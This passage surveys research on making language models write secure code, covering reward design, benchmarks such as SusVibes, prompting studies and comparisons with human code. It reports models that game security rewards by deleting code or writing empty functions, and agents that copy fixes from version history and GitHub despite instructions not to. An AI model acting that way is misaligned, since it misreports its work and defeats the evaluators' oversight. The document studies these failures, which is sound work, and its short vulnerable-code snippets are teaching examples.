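In the first stage, the researchers gave the model requests that tend to produce flaws, together with the relevant rules, and had it reason about security before answering. When asked to load a YAML file, for example, the model should recall that `yaml.safe_load` is safer than `yaml.load`. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on one that passed the checks, if any did. The fine-tuning examples contained only a short reminder of the guidelines, so the model had to learn to recall the specific rules itself.

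The second stage used about 143,000 prompts. Of these, 78,000 were designed to elicit vulnerable code, 46,000 were ordinary programming tasks, and the rest were requests for help with attacks or questions about security. Amazon's static-analysis tool CodeGuru checked the code for vulnerabilities, and unit tests checked the answers to the ordinary tasks.

At first, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed its checks and 0 if it didn't. The model then learned to score well by writing no code, since an answer without code has no vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues changed the reward for security tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for an answer without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. They still rewarded answers without code because the model should refuse malicious requests, and because they consider a refusal better than a vulnerable program.

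The training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four answers is secure, one is a refusal and two are vulnerable, the average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. The secure program gets an advantage of about 1.2, the refusal 0.8, and the vulnerable programs −1.0 each. Training therefore makes the refusal more likely too. Even so, the finished model refused harmless requests less often than the original, probably because training also penalized unnecessary refusals.

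Liu and colleagues measured each stage on a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | Security | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval | Security | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| HumanEval+ | Function | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | Function | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |
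| CWEval (Python) | Both in the same program | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The security scores rose sharply and the functional scores hardly changed, but the share of programs that were both secure and functional rose by only four points. All the reported CWEval scores are multiples of four, which is consistent with a set of 25 tasks. If there were 25, the four-point gain amounts to one task.

An obvious remedy is to reward a program both for working correctly and for being secure. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses the reward 0.6 · R_func + 0.4 · R_sec, where R_func is the share of tests passed and R_sec falls when the Python scanner Bandit finds a flaw. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit found no flaws in any program, so R_sec was always 1. A security reward that is the same for every program can't train a model to write more secure code. The formula also gives 0.4 to a program that fails every test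 if Bandit finds no flaws in it.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the scanner with a second language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities, because they considered scanners too slow for training and limited to too few types of flaw. Their method, SecCoderX, uses 24,000 generated requests, each likely to lead to a particular weakness in the code, and the second model checks the answer for it. On four test collections, the second model caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but about four in ten of the programs it flagged were not vulnerable.

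Wu and colleagues also needed to stop the model from deleting features. Since writing tests for 24,000 requests would have been too expensive, they compared each new program with the one that the same model wrote before the training. The reward is

*r* = *r*_fmt + *r*_vul + *r*_len + *r*_vul · *r*_len · (1 + *r*_ast).

The format reward *r*_fmt is 1 if the answer presents its code correctly. The security reward *r*_vul is 2 if the second model finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length reward *r*_len is 1 if the new program is no more than 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one, and falls to −2 for large changes. The structure reward *r*_ast measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1, ignoring names.

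A secure program of suitable length with a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 · 1 · 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of the same length gets 2, and an empty program gets 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 · (−2) · 1 = −3, so deleting all the code gets a lower reward than leaving the vulnerability in.

On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functional score slipped from 57.3% to 56.3%. Wu and colleagues also report an "effective safety rate", which multiplies each program's functional score by 1 if it is secure and by 0 if it isn't, then averages the results. It rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, a real but modest gain. (On one of the two benchmarks another language model, not tests, judged function.)

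In the same comparison, SafeCoder reduced the effective safety rate to 20.2%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that it reduced the joint score on CWEval from 48% to 20%. These results look very different from SafeCoder's own, but both teams applied the method to models that had already been instruction-tuned, a case that He and colleagues had explicitly left for later work. The benchmark also matters, because SafeCoder's original evaluation never tested security and function on the same program.

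### Judging the same program on both counts

Dai, Xu and Tao looked for this problem in SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, CodeGuard+ and PromSec. Their 2025 paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (originally titled *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*), has been accepted at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. CodeGuard+ constrains which tokens the model can choose as it writes and adds security hints to the prompt. PromSec runs a scanner on the finished program, repairs the flaws, and derives a new prompt from the repaired code.

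The researchers tested these methods on up to seven models with two collections of more than 1,100 Python tasks each. They ran unit tests and three scanners on every program. The main score, Secure-Pass@1, counts a program only if it passes all the tests and no scanner finds a flaw.

PromSec's effect on GPT-3.5 is typical. On BigCodeBench, one of the two collections, the share of programs that Bandit considered secure rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all the tests fell from 51% to 32%, so the combined score, Secure-Pass@1, fell from 32% to 24%. On two open models, PromSec cut the combined score by more than half. CodeGuard+ raised it on CodeLlama and Mistral, but had an advantage because the researchers chose its hints based on the flaws scanners had found in the original model's answers.

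One example shows how a program can become "secure" by losing its purpose. The task was to create files with a random number in each and reset the cursor to the start of the file. In simplified form, the model's programs before and after CodeGuard+ were:

```python
# Before: works, but accepts any folder the caller names
def create_files(folder, count):
    os.makedirs(folder, exist_ok=True)
    paths = []
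    for i in range(count):
        path = os.path.join(folder, f"file_{i}.txt")
        with open(path, "w") as f:
            f.write(str(random.randint(0, 9)))
            f.seek(0)
        paths.append(path)
    return paths

# After: creates nothing
def create_files(folder, count):
    pass
```

The first version lets an attacker who controls `folder` write outside the intended directory. A scanner finds no flaw in the second version because it doesn't write anywhere. From the first version to the second, the security score rises from 0 to 1, the functional score falls from 1 to 0, and the combined score stays at 0. The usual evaluation would record only the security gain because it measures function on different tasks. Discarding programs that don't compile, as the SVEN and SafeCoder teams did, would not remove the second version, because an empty function is valid Python.

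DeepSeek-Coder originally wrote about 146 programs for BigCodeBench that worked but had a security flaw. With SVEN, 69 of these became secure but stopped working, and the researchers found on inspection that 75% of the 69 had simply lost the vulnerable code. With PromSec, 63 programs became secure but stopped working, and 92% of them had lost the vulnerable code. A few of the others were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

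The methods also broke 42% of the programs on BigCodeBench that were originally both secure and functional, and made about 4% of the secure programs insecure, averaged over all models and methods.

It is also uncertain how much the methods improved security, because the scanners disagree. CodeQL rated 99% of the programs GPT-4o wrote for BigCodeBench as secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%. Dai and colleagues conclude that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In a small sample they checked by hand, CodeQL flagged two of the 21 programs with a real flaw, Bandit three and Bearer nine. A language model used as a scanner flagged all 21, but it also flagged all 21 secure programs in the sample.

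The functional results warrant some caution. The researchers used older and mostly small models, to match the original papers, and did not test PurpCode or SecCoderX. The tests for the second collection, SecCodePLT+, are also questionable. A language model wrote the inputs, and the expected outputs came from running one reference solution. GPT-4o passed all the tests on fewer than 9% of these tasks, compared with 60% on BigCodeBench. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but such tests may also reject programs that satisfy the request differently from the reference solution.

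### Asking for secure code

A user can't retrain a commercial model but can prompt it to write secure code. In He and Vechev's experiments, adding the comment "The following code is secure" to the prompt of a 2.7-billion-parameter model had no useful effect. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security company IOActive, tested newer models.

The main test covered 27 systems, including 23 models and several coding products. Each received 730 prompts that didn't mention security, and automatic detectors gave each answer 2 points if it was secure, 1 if the protection was incomplete, and 0 if it was vulnerable. The average score was about 59% of the possible points, and nearly a third of the answers scored 0.

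For nine of the models, Flood then repeated the test with increasingly explicit instructions. The first step added only "Write secure code". The next two named the threat and set out security principles, the fourth showed examples of secure and insecure code, and the last asked the model to review and repair its own answer. The scores for four of the six levels were:

| Model | Security not mentioned | "Write secure code" | Code examples | Self-review |
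|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 | 56.8% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1% | 51.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 55.6% | 54.6% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 56.3% | 51.0% | 56.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (7B) | 57.0% | 51.8% | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder (33B) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
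| CodeLlama (34B) | 60.3% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

The instruction "Write secure code" lowered the scores of seven of the nine models, and only the two Claude models improved. Flood had expected every step to improve the code. Code examples worked best on average and helped six models, but the other three scored lower than with no mention of security.

The smaller differences may be chance. When Flood ran the same prompts five times at the most random setting, a model's total varied by 6.65 points on average, and about 14% of individual tests had both fully secure and fully vulnerable results. The Claude models' improvement is more convincing because both scored higher at all five levels of security prompting.

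The detectors may also be unreliable. StarCoder2, an older open model with 15 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-5.4, which is unlikely if the scores measure security well. The report's 100% failure rate for SQL injection in JavaScript is based on 27 answers from 27 systems, apparently to a single prompt. Nobody tested whether the programs worked, so a model could have raised its score by leaving features out, as in Dai and colleagues' example.

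Despite these weaknesses, the results suggest that a general request for security is a poor substitute for specific instructions. They are compatible with Andročec's finding that a list of security requirements roughly halved the number of flaws, since the list specified what the agent should protect.

### What is known about the leading laboratories

The training experiments above use open models, whose parameters researchers can change. They show that training can make safe code more likely, but they don't show that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google used this kind of training to get their models to write safe code.

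In February 2023, GitHub introduced a system that blocks insecure suggestions in Copilot. According to He and Vechev, GitHub described it in a brief blog post without an evaluation, and at the time it covered only SQL injection, hardcoded credentials and file paths that escape their intended folder. They think it probably filters code after the model has written it, which would leave the model itself unchanged.

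OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches a model written safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning to train it to apply them. The method concerns safety in general, not vulnerabilities in code, but Liu and colleagues adapted it to create PurpCode. OpenAI has also described training Codex on conflicting edits, which is meant to protect users' files.

None of this shows how much secure-coding material went into the models behind Claude Code or Codex, or what effect it had. It is therefore only a plausible inference that secure-coding training explains the safe database queries in Tenzai's applications. Besides the frameworks, the products around the models also seem to contribute. In Flood's test, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own and 78.7% inside the Codex application, with no further training and no special security instructions from the user. Adding a security "skill", a package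 of specialised instructions, raised the score to 83.8%.

### Why security training doesn't reveal the refund policy

Suppose a training pair contained the online shop's `cancel_order` function, once with an unsafe database query and once with a safe one. Both versions would have the same `refund_amount`, because the method depends on the two programs doing the same job. In SafeCoder, the mask would give the refund line a weight of 0. In SVEN, the third loss term would keep the model's predictions for that line close to what they were before training. A model that was likely to write a full refund before training would still be likely to write one afterwards, regardless of what the shop's owner wanted.

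Reinforcement learning is a different way to train the model, but it adds no information about the shop. PurpCode's reward for security tasks is 1 for a secure version of either program A (full refund) or program B (refund for unshipped goods only), and 0 for an insecure version of either.

SecCoderX can reinforce a model's wrong guess about what the user wants. Suppose the model originally wrote program A with an unsafe query. A repaired version that keeps A's refund rule might have a structural similarity of 0.95 to the original, while one that uses B's rule might have 0.85. If both are secure and of suitable length, they receive rewards of 7.9 and 7.7, so the wrong program gets the higher reward if the owner wants B's rule. Wu and colleagues designed the comparison to preserve what the model could already do, but when a request doesn't specify the refund rule, the comparison also helps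 preserve the rule the model assumed.

A company could reverse this preference by fine-tuning a model on its own code and on tests that encode its refund policy, but the model might then apply that policy when writing code for other shops.

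## Feature requests in real repositories: working code that is insecure

The training experiments mostly judged short, standalone programs. Coding agents often add features to other people's large projects, and studies of that work have produced the strongest evidence against the claim that generated code has few severe security flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from 100 open-source Python projects. When human programmers first built each feature, they introduced a vulnerability that was later fixed. These vulnerabilities cover 79 CWE types.

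### How a repaired flaw becomes a task

Zhao and colleagues began with about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities and narrowed them to about 450 repairs in Python projects that had also changed the project's tests. For each one, they took the project as it stood just before the repair, with the flaw still in it, and made a task in three steps:

1. A coding agent deletes the vulnerable feature.
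2. A second agent writes a feature request for the missing code, under instructions not to mention security.
3. A third agent goes through the repaired version line by line and checks that the request requires or reasonably implies each line. If it doesn't, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

Each task has functional tests, which the project had before the repair, and security tests, which the programmers added with the repair. The agent can use the functional tests but has no access to the security tests. The researchers kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would also accept secure solutions that differ from the original repair, and rewrote the tests that were too narrow.

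The average project has 236,000 lines of code. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average, and the security repair accounts for about 30.

Because of the third step, an agent should be able to work out a secure solution from the request and the repository, without needing a policy that only an owner could supply, like the shop's refund rule. A low score is therefore evidence about the security of the agent's code, but little evidence about how well it handles unstated wishes. The researchers also gave every agent a general reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities".

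### What happens to 100 requests

The setup with the most working solutions was SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, running Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Out of 100 requests, then:

- 43 end in code that fails the functional tests.
- 45 end in code that works but has a security flaw.
- 12 end in code that works and passes the security tests.

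Of the solutions that pass the functional tests, (57.0 − 11.8) / 57.0 = 79.3% are insecure, so a user who accepted all of them would accept a vulnerability about four times out of five.

Zhao and colleagues tested three agent programs with four models each. On average, the 12 setups produced working and secure code for only 8.4% of the tasks, and the best setup did so for 12.9%. More capable models didn't reliably write more secure code. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for 37.1% of the tasks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four models solved, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over the agent programs.

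Hints about the flaw helped only a little. When SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet was told which type of weakness each task involved, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. In another variant, the agent first had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list of all the types in the benchmark. The share that both worked and were secure rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell seven points to 50.0%.

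The agent chose about seven types per task in that variant. In about 56% of the cases where its code worked but was insecure, those types included the right one, and the agent still wrote the flaw.

### A link that runs a script

One of the tasks comes from Wagtail, a system for managing websites. Editors write pages in their browser, and Wagtail converts what they write into HTML. The request is to implement `link_entity`, which converts links. The function should handle links to pages on the same site, which have an `id`, and links to outside addresses, which have a `url`, and it should keep the link's text.

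OpenHands, another open-source agent program, ran Claude 4 Sonnet on this task and produced code that amounts to this:

```python
def link_entity(props):
    link = {}
    if props.get("id") is not None:        # a page on this site
        link["linktype"] = "page"
        link["id"] = props["id"]
    else:                                  # an outside address
        link["href"] = props["url"]
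    return create_element("a", link, props["children"])
```

The function copies an external URL into the page unchanged. If the URL begins with `javascript:` instead of `https:`, a browser that follows the link runs the rest as JavaScript. Anyone with an editor's account could add such a link, wait for an administrator to click it, and then act with the administrator's rights. Escaping HTML's special characters protects ordinary text but doesn't help here, because `javascript:alert(1)` contains none. Wagtail's fix replaces `props["url"]` with `check_url(props["url"])`, which accepts only URLs with safe prefixes.

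Two simplified tests show why nobody noticed:

```python
# Functional test: an ordinary address arrives unchanged
assert "https://example.org" in convert_link("https://example.org")

# Security test: a script doesn't become a link
assert "javascript:" not in convert_link("javascript:alert(1)")
```

The agent's code passes the first test and fails the second. SusVibes includes only tasks in which the vulnerable version passed every functional test, so those tests cannot catch the original flaw. This is realistic, because the human-written code had passed the same tests despite the flaw, but it also excludes any vulnerability that ordinary tests would have exposed.

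### Memory errors in C and servers built from scratch

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, criticise SusVibes because the code around a flaw may change a great deal between the flaw's first appearance and its repair. They traced vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects to the changes that introduced them, and gave agents the same requirement and version of the code that the human programmer had started from. Of 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities, 105 passed their checks and became tasks. All of them concern memory safety, for example code that writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it.

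Chen and colleagues ran a program that triggers the original flaw, then used the static-analysis tool Semgrep to look for new ones. SusVibes doesn't look for new flaws, so some solutions it counts as secure may contain a different vulnerability. The best setup Chen and colleagues tested, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working and secure code for 25 of the 105 tasks, or 23.8%. The other 76% includes code that didn't work, so it isn't a vulnerability rate.

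*BaxBench* (2025) tests new programs instead. The agent or model builds a server application from a description in each of 392 tasks, which combine 28 kinds of application with 14 frameworks. In the original experiments, even the leading models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. Scores have since risen, and by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 56.1% without a security reminder and 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses to avoid, according to *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026). The best score on SusVibes at that time was 17.3%.

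### Newer models and copied answers

The security company Endor Labs uses SusVibes to score commercial agents on a public leaderboard, the Agent Security League. Endor Labs sells tools for checking generated code, so it benefits from low scores. But when Compagna repeated four of the original experiments, the results were close to the original ones. For instance, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working and secure code for 6.5% of the tasks, compared with 6.0% in an early version of the paper.

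Some newer models then scored suspiciously well. Each project included its version history, which contained the fix, and the agents looked it up despite instructions not to. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks. Its score for working and secure code fell from 64.0% to 1.5% once Compagna discounted those solutions. The top three entries on SusVibes' own leaderboard, which had scored between 36% and 48%, fell to under 6%. After Endor Labs hid the history, some agents downloaded the fixed file from GitHub. Endor Labs now checks for copying and counts both copied solutions and those memorized from training as failures.

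Compagna also found that 21 of the original 200 tasks had security tests that were too strict. One test for the page-building library Jinja required the error message "Spaces are not allowed", so it failed an agent whose code blocked the attack but worded the message differently. The League scores only the remaining 179 tasks.

The scores below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The scores in the last row come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (November 2026).

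| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
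| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

The 79.3% from the original paper therefore no longer describes the best models. Within Claude Code, the share of working solutions that were secure rose from 13% with Sonnet 4 to 43% with Fable 5.1. The last row is harder to interpret because Endor Labs rejected 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, judging that the model had remembered them from training. Those rejections probably explain most of the drop in working code.

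Even so, 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions had a security flaw. About 50 of every 100 requests ended in code that worked but was insecure. Only 13 in 100 counted as not working, and about half of those counted that way because the model had remembered the answer. On these tasks, the best models leave more security flaws than functional mistakes, contrary to one weak version of the hypothesis.

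Even if remembered answers count as successes, Fable 5.1's score for working and secure code rises to only 41.3% and Opus 5's to only 46.4% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

Small differences between rows mean little, because scores vary between runs of the same agent. When Compagna ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks, its score for code that both works and is secure ranged from 25% to 35%. The agent program also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code.

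### Why new web applications look safer

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tenzai and Xint, which rarely found injection flaws in the small new applications they examined. Injection is the League's largest category, with 70 tasks. The 13 setups that Compagna had tested by April 2026 solved an average of only 5.9% of them securely.

Part of the difference must come from how the researchers chose the tasks. Suppose people build 1,000 features and leave a vulnerability in 20 of them. An agent that built the same 1,000 features might leave vulnerabilities in 50 of them, including 12 of the 20 that people got wrong, since what is hard for people is often hard for a model that learned from their code. On a benchmark made of those 20 features, 60% of the agent's solutions would be insecure, although the rate over all 1,000 is 5%.

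These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure them, researchers would have to give the same agents a random sample of features from the same projects, including features that people built safely. SusVibes and SecureVibeBench contain only features that people built insecurely, so the original human solutions would all score zero. The benchmarks therefore can't show that agents are worse than human programmers.

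A second difference is that in some SusVibes tasks the agent may have to write the defence itself. These tasks come from Django, Flask, Jinja and html-sanitizer, libraries that other applications rely on for protection.

The original flaw in html-sanitizer, which removes dangerous code from web pages, was that the library cleaned the text before converting unusual characters to their ordinary forms. An attacker could write `<script>` with the wide characters used in East Asian typesetting. The cleaning step left this text in place as harmless, and the conversion then turned it into a working script. Of all the setups on the leaderboard in September 2026, only Claude Code with Fable 5.1 avoided this flaw.

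Ong and Vikati's comparison of two frameworks supports this explanation for new applications, but for existing projects it remains an inference from the list of projects. The higher scores on BaxBench are also consistent with it, and Compagna attributes them to building from scratch instead of working inside real software. But BaxBench also covers far fewer types of weakness and doesn't select tasks based on past human failures, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the higher scores.

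### Copying the code next door

One explanation is that agents imitate insecure code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by keeping the task the same and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents built 96 server applications, adapted from an extension of BaxBench, in a repository that already held other finished applications. The agents didn't need these existing applications for the task. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower on average than when the repository held no other applications.

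The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects. Agents had to fill in missing code where a memory error had once occurred. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, for example because it checked that an index was within bounds. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often in the other task, where the similar code was less secure.

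The first figure compares insecure neighbours with none, while the second compares bad examples with good ones, so it also includes the benefit of a good example. Still, the second effect is large, and the agents included recent ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure solutions, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own choices may be wrong, but this one matches the experiment's results. Telling the agents to follow the existing style increased the copying, and warning them about existing code reduced it but did not stop it.

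So agents write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. Sun and colleagues didn't vary the code around the SusVibes tasks, so how much this effect contributed to those scores is unknown. In the web applications, which are closer to Tenzai's, the effect was too small to explain much of the gap.

The size of the change doesn't explain the scores consistently either. With SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, 23% of the working solutions were secure when the reference solution changed one file, and 10% when it changed more than two. With Gemini 3 Pro, the shares were 35% and 38%. Only 33 of the 186 tasks have reference solutions that changed more than two files, so a few solutions could shift either result.

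### Facts that are somewhere in the repository

Some flaws are visible only to someone who knows how the rest of the project works. Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home, lets users read its error log through a web address. The vulnerable version set this up in one line:

```python
hass.http.register_static_path(URL_API_ERROR_LOG, log_path, False)
```

This line lets anyone read the log, which may contain sensitive data, because Home Assistant serves static files without checking for a login. The line itself gives no sign of this. In Compagna's test, Fable 5.1 read the code that serves static files, found that it bypasses the login check, and wrote a version that requires a login. At the time, no other setup on the leaderboard had solved this task.

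The Django task that Zhao and colleagues analyse is similar. When somebody tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django still runs a dummy password check so that an attacker can't tell from the response time whether the account exists. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords for existing accounts. Its version returned "no" immediately for accounts without a usable password, so an attacker who times the responses can tell that those accounts exist. A programmer has to know about the dummy check to see the problem.

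Both requirements are general, since hardly any owner wants to publish error logs or reveal who has an account. To meet them, the agent needs a fact about the project. It can find that fact in the repository, whereas it could not find the shop's refund policy there.

The experiment with hints partly tests this explanation. Naming the weakness added only 3.3 working and secure solutions per 100 tasks, as one would expect if the agent more often lacked a fact about the project than a general warning. For example, an agent warned about "information exposure", the catalogue's name for Home Assistant's flaw, still wouldn't learn from the warning that static files need no login. But the researchers tried the hints with only one model, and an agent may also ignore a hint it understands. A more direct test would put the missing fact in the request and check whether the flaw disappears.

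## Human and generated versions of the same functions compared

To find out whether generated code has more severe flaws than human code, researchers need to give people and models the same tasks, and must not choose those tasks based on who got them wrong. SusVibes did choose its tasks that way. In the largest comparison that met both conditions, generated code had more severe flaws than human code in Python and Java, but fewer in C.

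Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, began with 787,562 functions that people had written in these three languages for about 34,000 open-source projects on GitHub. Each function has a docstring, a short written description of what it does. The models received the docstring and the function's signature (its name and parameters) but not the human code. For the online shop's refund function, a model might receive only this:

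```python
def refund_amount(order, items):
    """Return the amount to refund for a cancelled order."""
```

The model writes the rest of each function, and the researchers compare its version with the human original. Both versions implement the same description, so the result can't be explained by people giving models easier tasks.

Every function has three generated versions. Two come from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, open models with 33 and 32 billion parameters. The third comes from an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B for C and gpt-3.5-turbo for Python and Java. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) dates the gpt-3.5-turbo code to April 2023. In a trial on 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java functions, gpt-oss-20B wrote fewer vulnerable functions than gpt-3.5-turbo, so the age of the models probably explains part of the results.

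Semgrep searched every version for patterns associated with security flaws, while Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy looked for ordinary defects. Semgrep rates each finding as informational, a warning, an error or critical. Improta and colleagues count errors and critical findings as high-severity because these patterns carry a clear risk whatever the surrounding code does. Whether the milder findings matter depends on the context. Semgrep's findings are all pattern matches, and nobody attacked the functions to confirm them.

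The share of functions with at least one security finding was:

| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python, the findings in the human-written code are milder than those in Qwen2.5-Coder's code, though the two look about equally safe. Just over half of the findings in the human code concern one weakness, a missing check for unusual conditions, and Semgrep rates nearly all of these as informational. Excluding that weakness, the human functions have about 12,500 findings and the models' versions have between 26,000 and 39,500.

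Much of the difference comes from command injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a command to the operating system. Semgrep found 2,243 cases in the human functions and 13,419 in gpt-3.5-turbo's. It found between 1,200 and 1,300 cases of SQL injection in each of the four versions. So the models' code was about as safe as the human code in its database queries, but much less safe in how it ran commands.

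DeepSeek-Coder's 19.6% in Java is less alarming because about 62% of its findings are leftover debugging code or log entries that may reveal sensitive information. But all three models also had more high-severity findings than the human programmers. In Java, the human functions had 889 and Qwen2.5-Coder's had 1,409, while gpt-3.5-turbo had 7.3 times as many as the human programmers and DeepSeek-Coder had 10.9 times as many. In Python, the three models had between 1.6 and 10.9 times as many.

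Part of the gap may come from cutting the human functions out of their files. Python files usually load their libraries at the top, outside any function, so a rule that flags unsafe XML libraries can miss one in the human version but catch it in a generated answer that loads the library itself. This might help explain why Semgrep found one type of XML flaw 267 times in the human functions and 6,372 times in DeepSeek-Coder's. The human code has also been used and corrected for years, whereas the generated code is a first draft.

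### Why the result reverses in C

In C, the human functions had 13,565 high-severity findings, more than those of any model. Most were buffer overflows (writing past the end of reserved memory). The second line below can cause one, and the third can't:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);                        // copies all of input, however long
snprintf(name, sizeof name, "%s", input);   // stops when name is full
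```

An obvious explanation is that the models wrote less code, which leaves fewer places for a flaw. The last two columns here are rough estimates, based on the average length of each author's functions:

| Author of the C code | Average lines | High-severity findings | High-severity findings per 1,000 lines | All findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.4 | 13,565 | 1.8 | 8 |
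| gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 5,941 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 6,580 | 1.9 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 11,491 | 5.8 | 25 |

Per line of code, only gpt-oss-20B still has fewer high-severity findings than the human programmers, and the difference is small. When milder findings count too, every model does worse than the humans.

Which measure is fairer depends on why the generated functions are shorter. A model deserves credit for avoiding flaws if its shorter code does the same job, but not if the code leaves part of the job out. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models omitted things such as error handling, unusual cases and input checks, but they had no tests to confirm it. Some answers certainly did too little, since about 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions were empty or invalid, compared with 4% of the human ones. Semgrep can't find flaws in code it can't parse. When the invalid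 functions are excluded, it flags roughly 8.0% of Qwen2.5-Coder's functions and 9.3% of the human ones, which narrows the gap from 2.2 percentage points to 1.3.

Leaving things out can also make code less safe. Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024), in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, compared C code by GPT-4o with human solutions to the same programming exercises. One exercise was to create a graph with `V` nodes. In simplified form, the human version began:

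```c
Graph newGraph(int V) {
    assert(V >= 0);                        // reject a negative size
    Graph g = malloc(sizeof(GraphRep));    // ask for memory
    assert(g != NULL);                     // stop if there is none
```

GPT-4o's version had the `malloc` line but neither check, so a negative `V` would make the program request an enormous amount of memory. Across the exercises, a static-analysis tool found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's code than in the human code for problems from the practice site LeetCode, and 7.1% more for standard algorithms. Chong and colleagues took the human solutions from popular repositories, which may be more careful than average, but their result shows that the C advantage isn't a general rule.

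The counts of dangerous functions give little support to another possible explanation, that models choose safer library functions, such as `snprintf` instead of `strcpy`. Semgrep flagged a dangerous function 8,606 times in the human C code, about 5,700 times in gpt-oss-20B's and about 6,900 times in Qwen2.5-Coder's. Relative to the amount of code, both models used such functions more often than people did, and DeepSeek-Coder used them more often even in absolute terms.

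The models' code also had more flaws of other kinds, such as race conditions, in which an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it and before the program uses it. The human functions had 3,089 race conditions and DeepSeek-Coder's had 6,593.

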